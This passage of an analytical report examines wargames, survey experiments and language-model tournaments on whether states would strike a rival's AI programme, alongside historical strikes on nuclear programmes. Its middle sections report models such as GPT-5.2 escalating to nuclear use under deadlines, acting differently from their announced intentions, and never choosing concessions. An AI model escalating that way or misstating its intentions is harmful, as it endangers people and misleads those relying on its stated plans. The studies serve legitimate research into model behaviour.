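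Facilitators also influence the result through their rulings. At a run in Paris that TIME attended, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The link is plausible, but a different moderator might have ruled that China would buy chips elsewhere. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, and a system that one of them deployed in 2027 eventually wiped out humanity. TIME noted that the rules incorporate the designers' belief that powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous. In the nuclear game, the facilitator privately remarked that other countries would condone an attack, which may have influenced China's player as much as his own reasoning. A planner would want to know whether the player would still have attacked if the facilitator had told him to expect sanctions.

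The games' results are more robust on what an attack on AI infrastructure would accomplish. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and created mistrust. The missile strikes in "Optimal China" made control of Taiwan more valuable. These results don't depend on how a team wins or when the game ends, because they follow from AI development's need for scarce chips that come mostly from Taiwan. As long as that remains true, a government considering a strike on data centres would also have to decide what to do about Taiwan.

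## Controlled experiments with human players and with language models

In the game that ended with a Chinese attack on Alphabet, China's player had several reasons to attack, and a single run can't show which of them led him to do it. An experiment is more likely to show this, because the organisers put many groups through the same crisis and change one thing for some of them, chosen at random. If the choices of the two sets of groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the change is very probably the reason.

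Nearly all the experiments with human players concern nuclear or conventional threats. The only ones found on attacking a rival's AI programme are very small surveys, so most of this evidence applies to AI by analogy.

### Human teams with a way into the enemy's network

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 people in 115 teams through two crises, one milder and one more intense, between evenly matched nuclear states. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State" in a territorial dispute with "Other State". The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit (a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system), knowledge of a similar weakness in its own command system, both, or neither.

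In the games, the exploit led to the riskiest behaviour. Teams that had one became overconfident, put nuclear forces on alert and launched more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many scholars had expected the weakness to be more dangerous, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them while it still can. The weakness created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged teams to let junior commanders or automated systems launch weapons, which makes an accident more likely.

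This suggests another way to read RAND's Cyber Surprise sessions, in which players wanted to use their access to Chinese networks before LING MAO closed it off. The players attributed their eagerness to fear of a lasting shift in power. But having the access may have made them too confident that sabotage would work, which means overestimating q in the threshold formula. RAND could test this by running the scenario with some committees that have no access to lose. If those committees were just as keen to escalate by other means, fear would be the better explanation.

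*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 214 people from government, the military, intelligence and academia, in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group with a new AI-enabled weapon faces a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams learn that China wants either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

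China's posture affected what the teams did. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, although an experiment with only 48 teams could have missed a modest one. If AI crises are similar, organisers who vary only the technical evidence about a Chinese system may miss the strongest influence on players' decisions, which is what the players think China intends to do with it.

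Teams also differed a good deal before the experimenters varied any conditions. Some 94 per cent of teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that began by de-escalating. An organiser who compared one team that had a deadline with another that did not could easily mistake a difference in temperament for an effect of the deadline.

### Surveys about strikes

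Survey experiments omit the group discussion but allow much larger samples. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked Americans and Britons whether they would support a military strike to stop a country from developing nuclear weapons. They varied whether the country was a democracy, and found substantially less support for striking a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy. This scenario is about as close as the older literature comes to intervention against an AI programme, because the target has not attacked anyone and the danger is what it may soon be able to do.

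A later paper disputes what the respondents were reacting to. According to its abstract, reprinted in National Affairs' *Trigger warning*, the word "democracy" leads many Americans to assume that the country's people are mostly white, and this assumption explains much of the effect. Whichever side is right, changing one word in a briefing can change several of the reader's beliefs at once. "AGI" probably has this problem too, since a player may imagine a system that can launch a disarming cyberattack when the organisers meant one that can do most office work.

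The wording of the question also affects the answers. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about nuclear strikes on Iran during an imagined war. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, fewer than half preferred a strike that would kill two million civilians, but about 59 per cent would support a president who ordered one. Support was about the same when the death toll was 100,000. An exercise may therefore get more agreement if it asks advisers whether they would back the President's decision to sabotage a Chinese laboratory than if it asks what they would recommend.

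Survey experiments on AI programmes have barely begun. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early one that varied the arguments Americans read about an AI arms race, but it was about racing rather than attack. In *mikko's shortform*, mikko, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported two experiments with 39 and 40 people in the United States. Participants in the second had to decide, as president, whether to strike China after an AI breakthrough. The experiment tested whether making this decision changed their support for international cooperation on AI. There was no significant effect, though with so few participants, probably only a very large one would have been detectable.

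Another post on the forum, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, gives the text of such a scenario. China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China will hand it control of many systems, including military ones. China seems to be hiding its position to delay a response. No more reliable intelligence will arrive in time, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. Each of these details favours attacking, so nobody could tell which one persuaded a respondent who said yes. Changing them one at a time, perhaps beginning with the advisers' unanimity, would be more useful.

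### A tournament between language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play through a crisis hundreds of times in a few hours. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models act for rival states in simplified conflicts, and found that the models tended to escalate and to start arms races. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it led later researchers to investigate what makes a model escalate.

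Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, staged a tournament at King's College London between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell.

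At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95 per cent of them, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, also in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini ever chose it deliberately. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

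#### What happened when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline

Twelve games had a stated deadline. The other nine had none, but stopped after 40 turns if nobody had won. The table gives each model's record, excluding games against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

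GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it became extremely aggressive when there was one. Payne scored actions on a scale that reaches 450 for tactical nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and the median of GPT-5.2's highest scores rose from 175 to 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. It also reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen.

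One of those wars came in a game about regime survival. For 18 turns GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained, and it often did less than it had announced. From those turns, Gemini predicted a conventional attack. On the nineteenth, GPT-5.2 instead chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. A planner estimating C, the cost of retaliation, could make the same mistake by assuming that a rival that has tolerated years of cyber intrusions would also tolerate an intrusion that threatened its last chance to catch up.

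Payne tied the deadlines to particular stories, some of them about the survival of a regime or fear of a first strike, rather than adding a deadline to half of a set of identical scenarios. He acknowledges that GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding partly to higher stakes. But GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in deadline games about a military standoff, so the gravest stories can't explain all of the escalation.

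A deadline in this tournament ended the contest, which matters more for AI. A side that was behind on the last turn lost, and nobody could punish it afterwards for what it had done to avoid losing. If a rival were about to move its computers out of reach, a state that missed the deadline would lose one way of stopping it, but both countries would still exist the next day and the rival could retaliate. Payne's result is therefore better evidence about a state that thinks a breakthrough will settle everything than about one that only expects to lose a chance to act.

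In an essay on the tournament, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes GPT-5.2 explaining that its acceptance of risk was "high but rational under existential stakes". This is hard to fault if defeat is final, an assumption that came from the game's design. In every game about a rising and a declining state, the models also reasoned about acting before the balance of power shifted. But they had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so they may have been repeating their instructions.

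Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for the models to escalate than to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A planner who used these models to explore an AI crisis would probably see few negotiated endings, even where real governments would reach one.

### What moves a model towards war

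Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, gave up extended play to vary one factor at a time. He asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as a national leader and rate how strongly it favoured invading another country, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the most relevant of his five scenarios, which closely resembles Iraq in 2003, intelligence services warn that a sanctioned country may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction. Chupilkin calls this war preemptive, but it would be preventive. He varied seven facts, each with two possible values, and ran each of the 128 resulting versions 100 times. The average score was 33.

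| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Public support at home is high instead of low | +24 |
| A quick victory is likely instead of unlikely | +24 |
| The opportunity is closing soon instead of stable for a year | +3 |
| Civilian deaths are high instead of low | −6 |
| The economic shock is severe instead of modest | −6 |
| The attacker's military deaths are high instead of low | −6 |
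| International condemnation is universal instead of limited | −10 |

The chance of success, q in the threshold formula, had a large effect, and each of the costs that make up C had a smaller one. The effect of the closing opportunity was so small that it could easily have been chance. Chupilkin never varied the strength of the evidence that the country was rebuilding its weapons, which is the factor closest to p, so his experiment can't locate an intervention threshold, though it does show how somebody could look for one.

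Chupilkin gave four more models another of his scenarios, about a war over spheres of influence. The average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A closing window of opportunity raised Sonnet's score by 19 points but had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.0 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sonnet also became less willing to invade when victory was likely, so it may not have understood the scenario very well. Testing only GPT-4o-mini would have suggested that closing windows hardly matter, while testing only Sonnet would have suggested that they matter more than anything else. All five models are now old, but newer ones could also give conflicting results.

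#### Giving one side a goal

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in their War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the design of the game causes much of the escalation. They had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own agendas, and they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red some tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. When League and Dawson finally gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began to use nuclear weapons.

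League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and a menu full of nuclear options may encourage nuclear use. Other analysts blame the models' training material, which contains much more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying whether the players choose from a menu and whether they receive a goal. This would separate the effects of the menu and the goal, and any escalation that persisted without either would be harder to attribute to the game's design.

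The goal in their third version gave one side something to win, much as the rules of Intelligence Rising do for every team. Instructions can also have effects that their writers would not want. In a separate part of their study, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models the President's priorities: protect American service members, then limit damage to the carrier group, then avoid escalation. With these instructions, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, possibly because it gave most weight to the first priority.

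### Whether models can stand in for people

Lamparth and colleagues gave the carrier scenario to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to compare them with the 48 human teams. A single model simulated a whole team's discussion and then chose the team's actions. Of the 21 possible actions across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

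The simulated discussions were much less convincing. The imaginary advisers made short statements and almost never disagreed, even when Lamparth and colleagues told the model to make them disagree. Making every member of a team a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, had no significant effect on what the team chose. In Two Moonshots, the advice depended on whether a player worried more about China or about losing control of AI. A model that gives much the same answer for a pacifist as for a sociopath can't represent that kind of disagreement. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with people again to find out.

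A model could instead play only the adversary, as one did when CSIS ran its exercise for members of Congress. George Mason University's National Security Institute tested this in November 2025 with a five-turn game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026). In the game, 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged how realistic the opponent had been.

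They found ChatGPT's Russia coherent and often difficult to deal with. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard vessels, complained to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports and staged footage to make Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pushing. But the experts thought this Russia was too rational. It made no nuclear threats, never did anything out of proportion, and increased the pressure step by step, sometimes with little regard for what NATO had done. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

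ChatGPT's restraint looks very different from the behaviour in Payne's tournament, but the models and instructions were also different. Wolfe's organisers had told ChatGPT to treat the risk of escalation as a drawback, and she thinks this encouraged caution. An organiser who wanted a reckless China or a patient one could probably get either by rewriting the prompt, and the players would not know that the organiser had chosen the opponent's character.

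The experts could compare ChatGPT's moves with decades of Russian behaviour. China has never had to respond to an attack on its AI laboratories, so a panel of China specialists would have much less evidence for judging a model's moves. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the scenario. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. A model playing Beijing might similarly replay the Cuban missile crisis.

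### Testing a deadline in a threshold exercise

Organisers of an exercise on AI intervention could test the effect of the deadline. They would tell half the committees that China will move its system out of reach within a week, and the other half that the system will stay within reach for a year. Everything else, including the strength of the evidence, would be the same.

A deadline can be a good reason to change a decision, so a difference between the groups would not by itself show that the committees with a deadline had panicked. In the earlier formal example, a closing opportunity lowered the threshold for acting now from about 77 per cent to 25 per cent. Under the same assumptions, learning of the deadline gives advisers who put the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage at 50 per cent a reason to switch from waiting to attacking, but not advisers who put it at 10 per cent. If organisers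 had players write down their estimates beforehand, they could see whether those with low estimates switched too. If they did, the time pressure itself would be a likely cause.

Some players will arrive with a deadline already in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Telling such players that they have plenty of time may have little effect unless the briefing also explains why.

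The wording of the committee's task is also worth testing. "Prevent China from reaching AGI first" makes a Chinese lead a failure by definition, while "protect the security of the United States" allows players to decide that a Chinese lead is acceptable. Organisers could randomly assign each committee one of the two instructions and one of the two deadlines, and so test the effects of wording and deadline with the same committees.

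This would take far more runs than most exercises have had. Suppose 30 per cent of committees would recommend sabotage without the deadline and 60 per cent with it. Organisers would need about 42 committees in each group, or some 420 people at five to a committee, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Schneider and colleagues recruited more people than that, but the 52 Day After runs that Girven counted covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six runs each. Language models could play drafts of the scenario first to help organisers find wording that unintentionally changes the result. Organisers would still need human players to find the threshold.

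## Past decisions on attacking a rival's weapons programme

Players in an exercise know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Presidents and prime ministers have faced much the same decision in real life, mostly over nuclear programmes, and historians know enough about some of these cases to compare the leaders' decisions with the players'.

### China before its first nuclear test

The closest precedent involves the same two countries. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president would find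 a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

From satellites and spy planes, American officials knew where some of the main Chinese plants were, but they misunderstood what the plants did.

| Subject | What US analysts believed in 1963–64 | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Material for the first bomb | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
| The plant at Baotou | It contained a plutonium reactor | It processed uranium for enrichment |
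| The enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Too small to make weapons-grade uranium, and behind schedule | It produced highly enriched uranium by January 1964 |
| Date of the first test (estimate of August 1964) | After the end of 1964 | 16 October 1964 |

The analysts assumed that China would use plutonium because the other nuclear powers had started with it. Taiwan's intelligence service believed in 1963 that Lanzhou was already running, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken this seriously. The Cyber Surprise players felt unable to judge the situation without reliable intelligence, but officials in the 1960s drew the wrong conclusions even though they had photographs of the right buildings.

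In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China. The options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda, through blockade, sabotage and conventional air attack, to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought it unrealistic for the United States to use force on its own, because China might retaliate and the conflict might escalate. They thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and China quickly giving in.

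Kennedy therefore sought Soviet help. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". Bundy also approached the Soviet ambassador in May 1963 and September 1964, without success. These efforts failed even though the bitter quarrel between the Soviet Union and China seemed to offer a good basis for cooperation. The Robot Insurgency players wanted China's help, but no one was there to refuse it on China's behalf.

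Taiwan was more willing. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, visited Washington in September 1963 and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down planes sent to Baotou. He wanted to avoid another operation like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which he thought had been based more on hope than on realistic appraisal. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the plant at Lanzhou intact, and that plant was about to produce uranium for the bomb.

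#### A study that changed the question

While Kennedy and Bundy looked for ways to stop China's nuclear programme, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was studying what would happen if it succeeded. He concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. China's leaders would still have strong reason to be cautious, because the United States could strike China while remaining out of China's range. He expected the main effects to be political, as China's neighbours became more inclined to accommodate it, and thought the United States could counter these largely by continuing its existing policies.

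Johnson then examined the case for an attack in a study he finished in April 1964. An attack might remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not have found all the important sites, and even a successful attack would probably delay China's programme by only four or five years, after which China would be likely to rebuild underground. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He concluded that the threat did not justify great political damage or high military risks.

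On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the nuclear sites only if the United States and China were already fighting, or if the Soviet Union agreed to take part. The president approved this the same day. He was running as the candidate of peace in an election seven weeks away, and he badly wanted to avoid a war with China. It is unclear whether he read Robert Johnson's study of an attack, though he had been sent a summary of its main conclusion in the spring.

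China tested its bomb a month later and did not turn on its neighbours. Burr and Richelson think there is little dispute that an attack would have done more harm than good. But the advocates of action were partly right, because the test did push India and Japan to consider building their own weapons, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

In the terms of the threshold formula, officials changed their estimate of the loss, but had little doubt that the programme would eventually succeed. Kennedy had called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anybody in his government had systematically analysed what it would mean. The players in a two-hour exercise are in roughly the same position, whereas President Johnson's advisers had more than a year of staff work to draw on. A planner who wants to know what a government would do after careful study could therefore give some groups a short paper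 that questions how much a rival's breakthrough would matter.

### Iraq, North Korea and Stuxnet

Israel reached a different conclusion about Iraq. In 1981 its air force destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israel had approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities as early as 1977, and Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor in 1980. Osirak was officially a civilian facility, and safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, should have made it hard to use for weapons. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not trust the safeguards. He said after the raid that without it Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost.

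Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and did not start a wider war. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost the most important part of its programme and that France did not replace it. Its critics argue that the safeguarded reactor was a poor route to a bomb, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were.

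In 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors had found irregularities, and North Korea had announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after the agency asked for special inspections. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. According to Fuhrmann, officials held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the facilities in return for energy aid.

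The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, twelve years after signing it. The agreement may not have caused all of that delay, but Robert Johnson had expected an attack on China to delay its weapons programme by four or five years. Players who compare an immediate strike with a deal that might fail should remember that the effects of a strike also tend to be temporary.

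Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of cyber sabotage against a nuclear programme. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The worm damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but the plant's total output of enriched uranium continued to grow. If their estimates are right, the sabotage probably delayed Iran's programme by months rather than years. The plant was still important enough to be bombed in 2025.

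### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later. According to CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, Washington believed that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within a week. It also believed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had probably not decided to build a bomb but was likely under increasing pressure to do so. Talks had stalled, and officials were probably worried that they were running out of time to prevent an Iranian bomb.

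Players in Cyber Surprise reasoned in much the same way. Officials in 1964 also knew that their chance to prevent a test was disappearing, but they did not take it. Such a chance evidently matters much more to leaders who think they could not tolerate what would follow if they missed it.

Iran may have hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) calls this strategy a failure, because Iran's attempt to use its nuclear capability as leverage risked provoking the attack it was meant to prevent. A government that hinted it was close to AGI to gain respect could run the same risk.

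The bombing did severe physical damage. President Trump said it had "obliterated" the programme, but according to QOSHE's *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions*, an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at less than six months. The IAEA is concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors enter. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged.

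The uranium is a bigger problem. Before the attack, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. They have not returned to the bombed sites, and in November 2026 they could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, though it does not claim that Iran is using the uranium to make a weapon.

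Experts disagreed about the strikes from the start. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued that Israel had gained a small and probably temporary delay but had made a nuclear-armed Iran more likely in the long run. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, called the strikes a major gamble but thought they had upended a dangerous situation in which Iran was accumulating enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and expanding its missile force. He also thought the internal debate might strengthen the position of Iranians who wanted to keep the option of a bomb without building one.

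Neither view has been proved right, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, after further negotiations. The new war hit nuclear sites too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting subsided in April, but there was still no settlement by November. According to a Stimson Center analysis, the attackers justified their campaign as a way to stop an Iranian bomb but also said they wanted political change in Iran. It is therefore hard to explain the second war simply as the result of a failed first strike, though a state considering one strike should allow for the possibility of another.

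### How often states attack, and what it achieves

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and the early 2010s. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. States have considered many other attacks. In the 1980s, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. A group that orders a peacetime strike in an exercise is therefore doing something very rare, though serious discussion of one is fairly common.

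*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines what makes states more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so. It found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, the target had an authoritarian government, or their foreign policies diverged. Fear of retaliation did not appear to deter states. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, about 2.84, with a standard error of 1.01. That rules out a calculation error, but it does not show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

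The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with the decisions of 1964 and 1994, when American officials held back partly because of what might follow. Fear of retaliation may matter mainly when leaders who are already considering an attack decide whether to order it. This would be hard to detect statistically because there have been so few peacetime attacks.

Leaders can also overestimate the costs. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel then bombed the reactor itself, and few leaders condemned it. (An American strike might have provoked a stronger reaction.)

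In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel and Iran then exchanged direct attacks twice in 2024, so the war of June 2025 arguably fits their theory that earlier conflict makes an attack more likely better than it fits their forecast. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran's facilities were dispersed, some might be secret and its scientists could rebuild. The attackers did more damage to known plants than this might suggest, but afterwards a stockpile was missing and there was a plant that nobody had inspected.

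Iraq suggests that a strike can both delay a weapons programme and drive it underground. An attacker that gains two years but can no longer see what the programme is doing may have to decide whether to attack again on worse evidence than it had the first time. The most successful raids, on Iraq and Syria, hit programmes that depended on one main facility and were not close to a bomb. Attacks on such programmes are the most likely to work but the hardest to justify, because the danger is still years away.

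### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Amazon confirmed that Iranian drones "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that another drone landed close enough to a third in Bahrain to damage it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's UAE region went offline (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The failures disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

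It is unclear when full service returned. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. Late in March, drone activity disrupted its Bahrain operations again. By then Amazon was helping customers move to data centres in other regions while it tried to restore the affected sites, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The strike in Verdict's headline, reported on 1 April, came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies by name. Amazon did not immediately comment on the strike.

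Iran fired on the Gulf states in retaliation for the American and Israeli attacks that had killed Khamenei, not to halt AI development. Iranian state media said Iran hit the Bahrain site because it supported the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The attacks therefore don't show what evidence would lead a state to strike a rival's AI programme.

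Drones can disable large data centres, and much of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with AI. But customers could move their work to computers elsewhere, an option the operator of a bombed reactor does not have.

### How well the nuclear cases fit AI

Stokes's comparison between AGI and the early nuclear period is a useful guide to how officials prepare, but a much weaker one to whether an attack would work.

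An AI system is harder to destroy than a reactor because it can be copied. If an attacker destroyed the data centre where a Chinese company had trained its best system, the company would lose expensive chips and perhaps months of work, but it would keep the system if it had a copy elsewhere. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a surviving copy is Iran's missing uranium, though Iran can't duplicate that. But a copied system still needs powerful computers to run and improve it, and the large data centres that house them are hard to hide. An attacker could therefore hope to slow a programme, but it would have even less reason than Israel had in 1981 to expect one raid to remove the danger.

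China's bomb programme belonged to the state and served one purpose, whereas the most advanced AI systems mostly belong to companies that also sell ordinary services. Several companies may be working on the same problem, so an attacker trying to stop them all would have to hit more targets and would do more damage to civilian life. It would also have to decide whether the rival government was directing the work or merely allowing it. Israel's attack on Osirak shows that a civilian label does not protect a facility from a state that feels threatened by it. The Osirak programme also suffered when its foreign supplier refused to help, which suggests an alternative to force. After 1964, American officials used trade controls to try to slow China's nuclear work, and restrictions on advanced chips apply the same approach to AI.

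Inspectors gave outsiders a detailed picture of Iran's declared programme before the war. No comparable agency inspects AI laboratories in China or the United States, so a state considering intervention would start with less reliable information. If it attacked, it might also lose some of its existing sources. Chinese companies, for example, publish research and release some models that foreigners can study, but their government would probably order them to stop after an attack.

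In 1964 officials understood what a nuclear bomb could do, and aircraft collected debris that proved China had exploded one. Officials could measure Iran's progress by how much uranium it had and how highly it was enriched. AGI has no comparable measure, or even an agreed definition. Kennedy and Robert Johnson reached opposite conclusions about what a Chinese bomb would mean, even though the weapon was well understood. Officials facing a Chinese AI breakthrough would have to argue about what it was as well as how much it mattered.

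The biggest difference is that China now has nuclear weapons. When President Johnson decided against a unilateral strike on China, it had no bomb and could not reach American territory. A president who considered bombing Chinese data centres today would face a country that can destroy American cities. Nearly every nuclear programme that a state has attacked belonged to a country without nuclear weapons. The exception Fuhrmann gives is Iraq's missile attack on Israel's main nuclear site during the 1991 Gulf War, which missed. Some Americans urged strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered hitting China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict in 1969, but neither country attacked.

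## How exercises represent a surprise breakthrough, and what goes wrong

Aircraft collected debris from China's first nuclear test, but an AI breakthrough would leave none to collect. A president might first hear of one through a rumour about a laboratory or a company's boast, and officials would have to decide whether to believe it before deciding what to do. Exercise organisers have to fit this into a few hours. They can script the breakthrough, roll dice for it, let an umpire decide, or calculate it from a model of AI progress. Each method makes some part of the problem easier for the players than it would be for a government.

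### A scripted inject

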